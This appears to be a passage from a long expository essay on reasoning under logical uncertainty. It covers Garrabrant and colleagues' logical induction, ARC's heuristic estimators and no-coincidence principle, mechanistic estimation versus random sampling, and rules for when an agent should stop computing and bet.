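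A program that always prints 0.30103 would pass this test, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version that covers every simple series of sentences that looks like flips of a biased coin. Roughly, a series looks like this if, whenever a short, fast program picks out some of its sentences, the share of true ones among the first m picks stays close to the coin's bias p. The permitted gap shrinks approximately as 1/√m and is wider for longer programs. Real coin flips would meet this condition with probability 1.

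The algorithm passes the general test by choosing a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose answers it already has. For the Nth sentence, it tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A probability scores well if, for every short program that accepts the sentence, another short program narrows the class of accepted sentences to one where the share of true sentences is close to that probability. The algorithm needs to narrow the class because any sentence belongs to many classes with different shares of true sentences.

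The result holds in the limit. The first two numbers in the Benford series start with 2 and 7, so an agent that had worked out only those would have seen no leading 1s. Garrabrant and colleagues also didn't know whether their algorithm's answers converge for independent sentences. They asked whether any method could pass the general test and also converge to coherent credences, and logical induction does both.

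### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* describes a market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the agent's credence in the sentence on that day. A list of theorems grows each day, which the paper calls a deductive process. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The agent's task is to price sentences accurately before they reach the list.

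A trader is a program that outputs a plan each day for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on that day's prices and earlier ones. It must compute the plan for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so if it buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, which nobody knows yet. So on each day we consider every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, where consistency is again checked using only "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, across all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time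 trader exploits it.

This way of valuing shares avoids the earlier problem with bets that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though PA never proves either sentence. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it.

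### A trader who sells overpriced sevens

Consider a series of claims in which the nth claim is that the decimal digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out. Suppose the claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, meaning that in the long run one in ten is true, both in the whole series and in any endless selection a trader could make from it. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it. Now suppose that on each day n the market prices the nth claim at 15 cents.

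A trader might sell one share every day. But the digits take a long time to calculate, so by day 1,000 it could have hundreds of unsettled sales. The theorems listed by then don't rule out that all of those claims are true, in which case the trader would lose 85 cents on each. Its possible losses would grow without limit, so this strategy doesn't count as exploitation.

The trader should instead sell one share and wait. Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the theorems have settled its last bet, and it sells another share only when they have. It may have to wait an enormous number of days, but every digit is computable, so the wait always ends. After k settled bets, its profit is:

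0.15k − (the number of 7s among the k digits)

After 10,000 bets, the trader has collected $1,500 and paid out about $1,000. It may lose money early on, and will be down $2.50 if four of the first ten digits are 7s. But the share of 7s approaches 10%, so its profit eventually grows by about 5 cents per bet and can be below any given level only finitely many times. Its losses are therefore bounded, while its profit grows without limit.

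A real market's prices would move, and the trader's sales must vary continuously with them. The trader can sell nothing at 12 cents or less, a full share at 15 cents or more, and a proportional fraction in between. To limit its risk, it multiplies each sale by the fraction of a share it doesn't already have outstanding. This trader exploits any market that prices the claims at 15 cents or more infinitely often. The same method works for any price above 10 cents, and a buyer can do the reverse for any price below 10 cents. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

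### How to set the prices

The criterion would be useless if no program could meet it. *Logical Induction* constructs one that does, for any computable list of theorems.

First, suppose there is only one trader, and the market sets prices after receiving the trader's plan for the day. The trader trades shares in one sentence and buys 1 − 2p shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. At 30 cents it buys 0.4 shares, and at 80 cents it sells 0.6. At 50 cents it does nothing, so the market sets the price at 50 cents and the trader makes no money.

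The market needs a price for each of many sentences, and changing one price can affect the trader's orders for all the others. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whichever sentences are true. The program searches for a list of fractions close enough to this one that the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below $1.

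Traders' orders have to vary continuously with the price. One sentence that shows why is "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise, they would trade at every price. With continuous orders, there is a price at which they stop trading. In a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 80 cents.

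No polynomial-time trader should be able to exploit the market, so the second part of the construction combines all such traders into one. A program lists them by pairing each possible program with each possible polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that exceeds its limit. Each trader appears in many versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The construction scales down the orders of a version with budget b whenever they could take its losses beyond b dollars under any truth assignment not yet ruled out. The combined trader adds up all the orders, giving those of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^-(k+b).

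The weights ensure that the firm never loses more than $2 in total. If any trader could make unlimited profits with limited losses, one of its budgeted versions could too. The firm could then do the same, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. But the market sets prices that keep the firm's profit below $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### Hard sentences that a theory eventually settles

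A logical inductor learns patterns among theorems before it has their proofs. For example, a program may print 0, 1 or 2 for every input even though PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. For any one input n, PA can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but the run may take far longer than n days. The price of this claim on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof, and gain at least 10 cents each time. The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long the proofs are.

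The algorithm also applies to propositional formulas. If a fast program generates an endless series of unsatisfiable formulas, the price of "the nth formula is satisfiable" on day n approaches 0, even if the shortest refutations grow exponentially. On day n the agent still has no refutation of the nth formula, only a series of earlier formulas that turned out to be unsatisfiable.

When traders can't tell which members of a series are true, a logical inductor prices each one at the fraction that are true, as with the 7s. It also learns relationships between sentences. Suppose each group in a series contains seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices will rise and fall as evidence comes in, but their sum will approach $3.

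Good prices may still have a poor track record. *Logical Induction* describes a series of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster depend on whether the same remote digit of pi is even. The right price for each sentence is about 50 cents. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, the agent will seem to have been far too doubtful, and after a larger cluster of false ones, far too confident. The overall frequency of true sentences never settles. The paper therefore tests for pseudorandomness using selections spaced far enough apart that each sentence can be decided before the next one comes up, and 50 cents is correct by that test.

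Trolls can't make the prices diverge either, because the prices converge whatever order the theorems of PA come in, as long as a computable process eventually lists them all. If a fast program produces a series of theorems, and on each day n we use Bayes' rule to condition the prices on the first n of them, the result is still a logical inductor. Demski's mathematician only updates on what she hears, but a logical inductor's prices also change as it computes, so a trader can profit if the prices keep swinging.

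### Halting and independent sentences

If a fast program lists a series of machines that all halt, the price of "the nth machine halts" on day n approaches $1, even if the machines take much longer than n days to halt. If PA proves that none of the machines in a series halt, the price approaches $0.

Some machines run forever even though the agent's theory can't prove that they do. If ZFC is consistent, the 643-state machine that looks for a contradiction in ZFC is an example for an agent that reasons in ZFC. For such a machine, the price of "this machine halts" converges to something above 0. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. An agent planning around the machine can therefore learn to ignore the possibility that the machine will halt within any time that matters, even though the agent never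 becomes certain that it runs forever.

The price of any independent sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. If the price approached 0, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, and since the theory never refutes the sentence, there would always be an assignment in which each share is worth $1. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price can't approach $1.

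Little else about the limiting price is fixed. It must be coherent with the limiting prices of other sentences and at least C × 2^-κ, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The constant C is positive, but the theorem doesn't give its value. If κ is 1,000, the minimum is about C × 10^-301. These requirements don't determine whether an agent should price "PA is consistent" at 20 cents or 99 cents.

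### Slow learning and single sentences

*Logical Induction* calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set one day's prices, the algorithm tries lists of prices one by one and checks each list against every relevant combination of truth values for the sentences. If the traders' orders involve 300 unrelated sentences, there are 2^300 combinations. A stricter time limit on the traders would make the algorithm faster but cause it to miss more patterns.

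The weights in the construction also allow very slow learning. The firm makes less than $1, and its other traders can't lose more than $2 of its money, so trader k with budget b makes at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader that buys underpriced theorems is number 100 on the list and has a budget of $1. It can then make at most about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If it makes 10 cents on each purchase, this limit allows almost 10^32 purchases before the market must stop underpricing the theorems. The algorithm might learn much sooner, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

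We can bound the number of mistakes without knowing when the last one will happen. No program can take any sentence and name a day after which the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. Otherwise we could run the market until that day and look at the price, which would be at least 75 cents for a theorem of PA and at most 25 cents for a refutable sentence. This would separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. An agent therefore can't know when to trust a logical inductor, for the same reason that a troll can manipulate Demski's mathematician.

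The criterion also doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor. An agent choosing between a bet on the 10^100th binary digit of pi and a certain 0.6 therefore has no guarantee of a sensible price for that digit today. If the digits are pseudorandom, the prices of a long series of claims about them will approach 50 cents, and the agent will eventually take the 0.6 almost every time. The complaint by Mercier and colleagues about credences that are computable only in the limit applies here too.

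A logical inductor also doesn't decide which sentences deserve more thought, so it can't tell an agent when to stop calculating and choose.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, suggests using logical induction to predict what another program will do. Levine starts with FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. A version with a limit on proof length either finds a proof within the limit or doesn't, so it can't act on strong evidence that falls short of proof. A logical inductor could price the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continued. Levine presents this as a precise way for a bounded agent to update its confidence, but doesn't add new guarantees. The existing guarantees would help most over a long series of similar opponents,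 and least in a single meeting with an unfamiliar program.

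## Estimating truth from heuristic arguments

A logical inductor assigns good probabilities across a long series of similar claims, but its guarantees don't cover any single claim. Mathematicians often have firm views about single unproved statements. They usually rely on heuristic arguments, which give reason to think a statement is likely true without proving it. Many of these arguments treat a deterministic process as if it were random and work out the chance of each outcome.

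### Antihydra

Antihydra is a six-state Turing machine whose strange behaviour came to light in June 2024. Nobody knows whether it halts, and according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, nobody can find the sixth Busy Beaver number without solving the problem it poses. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces the machine to a few lines of arithmetic. It keeps a number a, which starts at 8, and a counter b, which starts at 0. Each step works like this:

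- If a is even, b goes up by 2. If a is odd, b goes down by 1.
- Then a becomes 3a/2, rounded down.

Antihydra halts if b ever falls below 0, which happens only if, at some point, more than two-thirds of the values of a so far have been odd. The first values of a are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the matching values of b are 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9.

Now treat each parity as a fair coin flip, and let q be the chance that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by one step three times, which has a chance of q³. So:

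q = 1/2 + q³/2

The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The counter gains half a point per step on average, so it has some chance of never falling back, and q is therefore the smaller solution. To halt from a value of b, the counter must fall b + 1 times, so the chance of halting is q^(b+1).

At the start, the chance of halting is 0.618, so halting is more likely than not. Three steps later, the counter is at 6 and the chance is about 0.034. BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of 2^38 steps (about 275 billion), after which the counter is above 2^37 and the chance of halting is less than 3 × 10^-28,723,042,565.

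Comparing the parities to coin flips is reasonable because, if we pick a starting number at random from 0 to 2^k − 1, every pattern of k parities is equally likely. With k = 2, for example, the starting numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 give even-even, odd-odd, even-odd and odd-even. But Antihydra always starts from 8, and nobody has proved that the parities from that start stay balanced. BusyBeaverWiki connects this question to Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)^n.

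An agent betting on Antihydra should not use that tiny number as its credence in halting, because some undiscovered pattern might eventually produce enough odd numbers to make the program halt. If the agent gives that possibility a credence of 1 in 10,000, its credence in halting is also about 1 in 10,000, and the 28 billion zeros in the heuristic estimate make no difference.

### The presumption of independence

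Multiplying the chances of separate coin flips is an example of a more general rule. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule and ask whether anyone can make it precise. The three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that hopes to use such arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. Their rule is that if we have estimates for two events A and B and know nothing about how they are related, we should estimate:

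P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

We should revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many primes x have x + 2 also prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln²N, giving about N/ln²N pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs. But the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for 3, 5, 7 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 32%. Adding the corrected probabilities for each number below one million gives an estimate of about 8,248 pairs, compared with the actual count of 8,169.

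The estimate can be wrong in two ways, which Christiano and colleagues call chance and defeasibility. Chance means that a particular range may have more or fewer pairs than expected. For instance, the corrected formula predicts about 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. Defeasibility is the risk that a new consideration will overturn the whole argument. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, with probability 1, until we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probability covers only chance, so the agent has to allow for defeasibility separately, as it did with Antihydra.

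The rule can also give middling credences to single statements. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, outputs a scrambled string of 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input makes that output all zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs independently has a 2^-256 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Such an input would be a certificate, but nobody can search through 2^256 inputs, and there may be no faster way to find out. An agent offered a ticket that pays $1 if such an input exists now has a reason to value it at about 63 cents, whereas Hacking's rule would have allowed almost any price.

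Christiano and colleagues looked through Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated from a sample that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments and had no formal standard for rejecting bad ones.

### Estimators that accept arguments

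A proof checker checks whether a proposed proof settles a statement. A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, takes a quantity X and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess at X. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is the probability that the statement is true. A proof checker needs only one valid proof, but an estimator needs a set of arguments because a later argument may undermine an earlier one.

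Nobody has built a good general estimator of this kind. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument makes the estimate of X at least 0, whatever other arguments the estimator has seen.
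- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

A simple estimator can give guesses that contradict each other. Suppose it accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and guesses the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator guesses 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its guesses add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so their true sum is 1. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each, which makes the sum correct.

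The pseudo-distributions from the section on satisfiability have the first two properties and respect a limited kind of proof, but their definition doesn't make unrelated quantities independent.

Demski's troll would have less power over an estimator with these properties. If the troll proves "if the twin prime conjecture is true, then this digit is 1", respect for proofs only requires the estimate that the digit is 1 to be at least as high as the estimate for the conjecture, which is already the case if both are 0.5. If the theorem counts as irrelevant to twin primes, the estimate for the conjecture must not change. However, "irrelevant" has no formal definition here, and finding one is a large part of the unsolved problem.

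The list doesn't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because some valid arguments move it further away. With Kosoy's number plate, ruling out small factors made the number look more likely to be prime, but it was composite.

In 2024, Christiano and other ARC researchers proposed a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form, given the same arguments π:

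estimate of (X − the estimate of X given π) = 0

For example, an estimator might give each of a thousand claims a probability of 0.5 and then, when asked how many are true, estimate 600. The second estimate implies that the probabilities are too low by 0.1 on average, so the estimator should have used 0.6. Avoiding such errors isn't trivial, because each original estimate is the output of a long computation, and the estimator may have to guess that output too. ARC's researchers found obstacles to building an estimator with no average error, even on some simple families of problems.

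### Coincidences that need a reason

The presumption of independence would be of little use if mathematics were full of exceptions with no pattern behind them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, there would be an explanation that made this unsurprising. Hilton, an ARC researcher, stresses that the reason can be a heuristic argument and need not be a proof.

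ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits in a way that another circuit could undo. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit with property P looks like an outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2^-n. The chance that none of them does is about:

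(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(−2^n)

For n = 10, this is about 10^-445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

The conjecture is that a polynomial-time program V can check reasons for property P. V reads a circuit and a piece of advice, then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length must make V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V must reject no matter what the advice is.

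V can't accept only the circuits that have the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of failures is 1, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and if nothing else distinguishes these circuits from the ones without it, V will accept those too.

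If the conjecture required V to reject 100% of the circuits without property P, instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. V would then accept a circuit, given the right advice, exactly when the circuit had the property, so the advice would be a certificate. Every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short certificate, which we can show by building a circuit from a formula F with n variables. The circuit splits its input into three n-bit strings, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if x satisfies F, and flips every bit of z otherwise. Running it twice restores the input, so it is reversible.

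When z starts as all zeros and x satisfies F, the output also ends in n zeros, so the circuit lacks property P. If no x satisfies F, an all-zero z always turns into ones, so the circuit has P. The circuit therefore has P exactly when F is *un*satisfiable. A footnote in ARC's post says "satisfiable" here, but the construction gives the opposite. An input that violates P is a certificate that the circuit lacks it, so P is a coNP claim and would have certificates if NP and coNP were equal.

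The 99% version may be as hard to settle as anything in complexity theory. Disproving it would also show that NP and coNP differ, provided that fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it is independent of ZFC, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

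Even a working V would not give a bettor a credence. Suppose V accepted 1% of random circuits and only one random circuit in 10^20 had property P. Then at most one in 10^18 of the accepted circuits would have P. V would show that a circuit has some special structure, but the bettor would still need an estimator to work out how likely that structure makes P.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's more recent work tests whether an estimator can match random sampling. The obvious way to estimate a program's average output over all its inputs is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents the matching sampling principle, which is that we can always do at least as well by reasoning from the program's structure.

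The estimator receives a program, advice about the program's structure and an error tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the program, and its squared error must be no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the program's structure instead of extrapolating from examples.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the advice could simply state the average. ARC therefore gave the program a second input c, called the context. The estimator must find the program's average output for a random c and match sampling on average over the values of c. The advice can't be much longer than the program's parameters, so in general it can't list an answer for every context.

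A circuit with 100 input bits shows how advice could help. It outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But the circuit might use only its first 10 bits. An estimator given this advice can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give 1.

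ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator should never assume that unchecked cases look like checked ones. Its example is a function that equals 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, and the 1,000 values we check add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000, which gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked values as independent with an average of 0, so it divides 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004.

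If the values do behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly a thousand times more accurate than the sampler's. But if the unchecked values also averaged about 0.04, the mechanistic estimate would be far off and the sampler's would be nearly right. ARC answers that such a bias would have a reason, which could be given to the estimator as advice.

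### Counting solutions and averaging networks

The estimator needs no advice for random problems, such as counting the satisfying assignments of a random 3-SAT formula, because they have no special structure to explain. As before, the presumption of independence gives a first estimate that about (7/8)^k of the assignments satisfy all k clauses.

The estimate needs a correction when clauses share a variable. Two three-variable clauses with no variable in common are both true under 49/64 of assignments. The clauses (p or q or r) and (p or s or t) are both true under 50/64, because making p true satisfies both. If the second clause is (not p or s or t) instead, the share is 48/64, because each value of p satisfies only one of them.

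A long formula has too many overlaps to track them all. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that adds the clauses one at a time. After each clause, it simplifies its record of which assignments satisfy the clauses so far, keeping the information likely to matter most for later clauses. In 2026 ARC reported that this roughly matches or beats sampling on random 3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. A similar method for the permanent of a random matrix, another quantity that is hard to compute, still performs worse than sampling.

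The 3-SAT result is less useful to a bettor than it sounds. At 4 clauses per variable, just below the density where random formulas stop having solutions, the expected share of assignments that satisfy a formula with 100 variables is (7/8)^400, or about 10^-23. If that is the true share, a program that always prints 0 has a smaller expected squared error than any sampler that takes fewer than 10^23 samples. A program can therefore easily match a sampler's error on such formulas without determining whether they have any solutions.

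ARC has firmer numerical results for neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that repeatedly multiply a list of n numbers by a table of random weights and then apply a simple function to each result. The standard function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights determine the network's average output over random inputs, but calculating it exactly usually takes too long.

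One heuristic method estimates a neural network's average output on random inputs without running the network. It starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes that distribution. For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a large network, the method tracks averages, variances, correlations between pairs of values and, for greater accuracy, relationships among three or more values. It discards finer details at each layer.

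Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, as long as the target squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. In tests on ReLU networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

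The results for rare events are closer to what a bettor needs. An event that happens once in 100 million inputs will almost never appear in a million samples, so the sampler will estimate its probability as 0. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using about the same number of arithmetic operations, sometimes estimates such a probability to within 30%.

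This success has several limits. The method often takes more wall-clock time than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to speed it up on real hardware. It gets worse as networks get deeper, and it relies on the weights being random. Details that the method drops can become important once a network is trained. ARC hopes to use advice gathered during training to identify which details to keep, but has not yet made this work. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, random sampling "remains a challenging baseline".

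The choice of baseline also affects how impressive the gains are. A reader commenting on *ARC progress update* argues that the benefit comes from using structure, with or without sampling. Samplers can use structure too. With a single ReLU, we can run each random input z together with −z. The average of the two outputs has a variance of about 0.09, compared with 0.17 for two independent inputs, so this nearly halves the error variance with no extra computation. That is far less than a factor of 100, but plain sampling is the weakest baseline ARC could have chosen. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that ARC has since launched, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on ARC's own methods.

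### Reasons that are missing or hard to find

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its larger plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he calls the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He also points out that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them like the one logicians created for proofs. Such a language would be a revolution in mathematics, and he thinks ARC's attempts haven't got very far.

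Matolcsi worries most about facts that come from outside the system. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in the model explains those events. If an estimator may accept this without explanation, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" that way, which would defeat the purpose of the research. Matolcsi also doubts that ARC can direct the search for explanations. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without learning any theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations could waste computation deriving a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

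In a 2026 reply, ARC concedes part of this. ARC was once willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from outside. It also no longer expects an explanation to cover every detail. The advice describes the system's main structure, and the estimator works out the rest by spending more time.

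This answers the worry about outside facts for questions of pure mathematics, where no data come from outside, but it doesn't answer the complaint about a formal language. ARC's successes so far are mostly on random problems, which need no advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to describe structure.

Even when a reason exists, an agent may be unable to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast observer can learn anything from its code except what it does. Someone could take a circuit with an obvious reason for property P and scramble it. The no-coincidence conjecture could still be true, because the advice could consist of the original circuit and a record of the scrambling, which V could check by repeating the steps. But an agent who receives only the scrambled circuit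 lacks this advice and would probably estimate the chance of property P as close to 0. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching a network's structure develop during training, which an agent given only a finished circuit cannot do.

Sometimes the presumption of independence also fails when no better heuristic argument is available. In a comment on one of Aaronson's blog posts, Joshua Zelinsky gives the example of x³ + y³ = z³ in positive whole numbers. There are about N² pairs x and y up to N, and roughly one in N² numbers of the size of x³ + y³ is a cube. Each doubling of N should therefore add about the same number of solutions, and the total should grow without limit, but the equation has no solutions. Zelinsky says that none of the proposed repairs to the heuristic is very satisfactory. ARC could reply that the proof that there are no solutions is itself an argument that any good estimator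 has to take into account, but this wouldn't help an agent who has to bet without the proof.

### Truths without heuristic support

Could every true statement at least have a convincing heuristic argument? Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, shows that the answer is no if a computer can check the arguments and only true statements have them. Let E be a program that checks such arguments, and consider the sentence:

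E accepts no argument for this sentence.

If the sentence is false, E accepts an argument for a falsehood, which we have ruled out. So the sentence is true, and E accepts no argument for it. Gödel's reasoning requires only that E check arguments mechanically and never accept one for a falsehood, so it applies even if E's arguments look nothing like proofs.

ARC's estimators don't come with that guarantee, since a good heuristic argument can support a false statement. Aaronson credits Christiano with the corresponding sentence, "P accepts no argument that this sentence is plausible", where P is a program that checks plausibility arguments. The sentence could be false. P would then accept an argument that it is plausible, and the existence of that argument would refute it. Aaronson finds this strange but not fatal, though it does limit which properties P can have.

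A program that prints probabilities also has trouble with sentences about its own output. If it prints a probability below 0.5 for "the estimator gives this sentence a probability below 0.5", the sentence is true, and otherwise it is false. The program's answer is therefore on the wrong side of 0.5 either way, although anyone else can run it and see the right answer. The matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average over random contexts, so an estimator can satisfy it despite failing on a few questions designed to defeat it.

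Aaronson's sentences don't refute Gowers's no-coincidence principle either. The principle applies to truths that seem wildly improbable, and no heuristic argument makes "E accepts no argument for this sentence" seem improbable. We even have a good reason to believe the sentence, namely that E accepts arguments only for truths, but E can't accept that reason.

A statement can also have strong heuristic support and no proof. Hilton points to John Conway's paper *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, which discusses problems similar to the Collatz conjecture. Conway called a statement "probvious" if a probabilistic argument makes it obvious, and he thought some such statements are true but unprovable. BusyBeaverWiki uses the same word for the claim that Antihydra runs forever. If that claim is true but unprovable, the coin-flip argument may be the best evidence anyone will ever have for it.

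## Rules of choice for agents that cannot verify first

An agent with a rough estimate of how likely a statement is to be true can act on that estimate now or calculate more first. To compare the two options, we can treat checking as another action and account for the time and computation it uses.

Suppose a bet wins 10 if a formula is satisfiable and loses 10 if it isn't, and the agent's credence that it is satisfiable is 0.6. Betting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent could check for free, it would bet only if the formula was satisfiable, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The check is therefore worth at most 4. It is worth much less to an agent that is already nearly sure. At a credence of 0.99, betting at once is worth 9.8 and betting after a free check is worth 9.9, so the check is worth at most 0.1.

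Most real checks are incomplete. Suppose the agent can run a solver for an hour, and the solver would find a satisfying assignment half the time if one exists. The agent then wins 10 with probability 0.3. If the solver finds nothing, the agent's credence drops to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the agent declines the bet. This plan has an expected value of 3, which is 1 more than betting without the check, so the hour is worth 1. A solver that would find an existing assignment only a quarter of the time is worth nothing here, because its failure would leave the credence at about 0.53 and the agent would still bet.

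### Stopping a search that may never halt

Now suppose the bet is on whether a program ever halts, with the same payoffs and credence of 0.6. Somebody who knows the answer will settle the bet, but the agent can check only by running the program. No run can show that the program never halts, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop running it.

We can derive one from a simple assumption. If the program halts at all, it has a 10% chance of halting on each day that it is still running. After t days without halting, Bayes' rule gives the agent's credence p_t that it will ever halt:

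p_t / (1 − p_t) = 1.5 × 0.9^t

First, suppose an agent plans to bet only if it sees the program halt. The chance that the program halts on the next day is 0.1 × p_t, and seeing it halt would be worth 10. If each day of running costs c, another day is worthwhile when 10 × 0.1 × p_t > c, which simplifies to p_t > c. Since p_t only falls, once a day isn't worth its cost, no later day will be.

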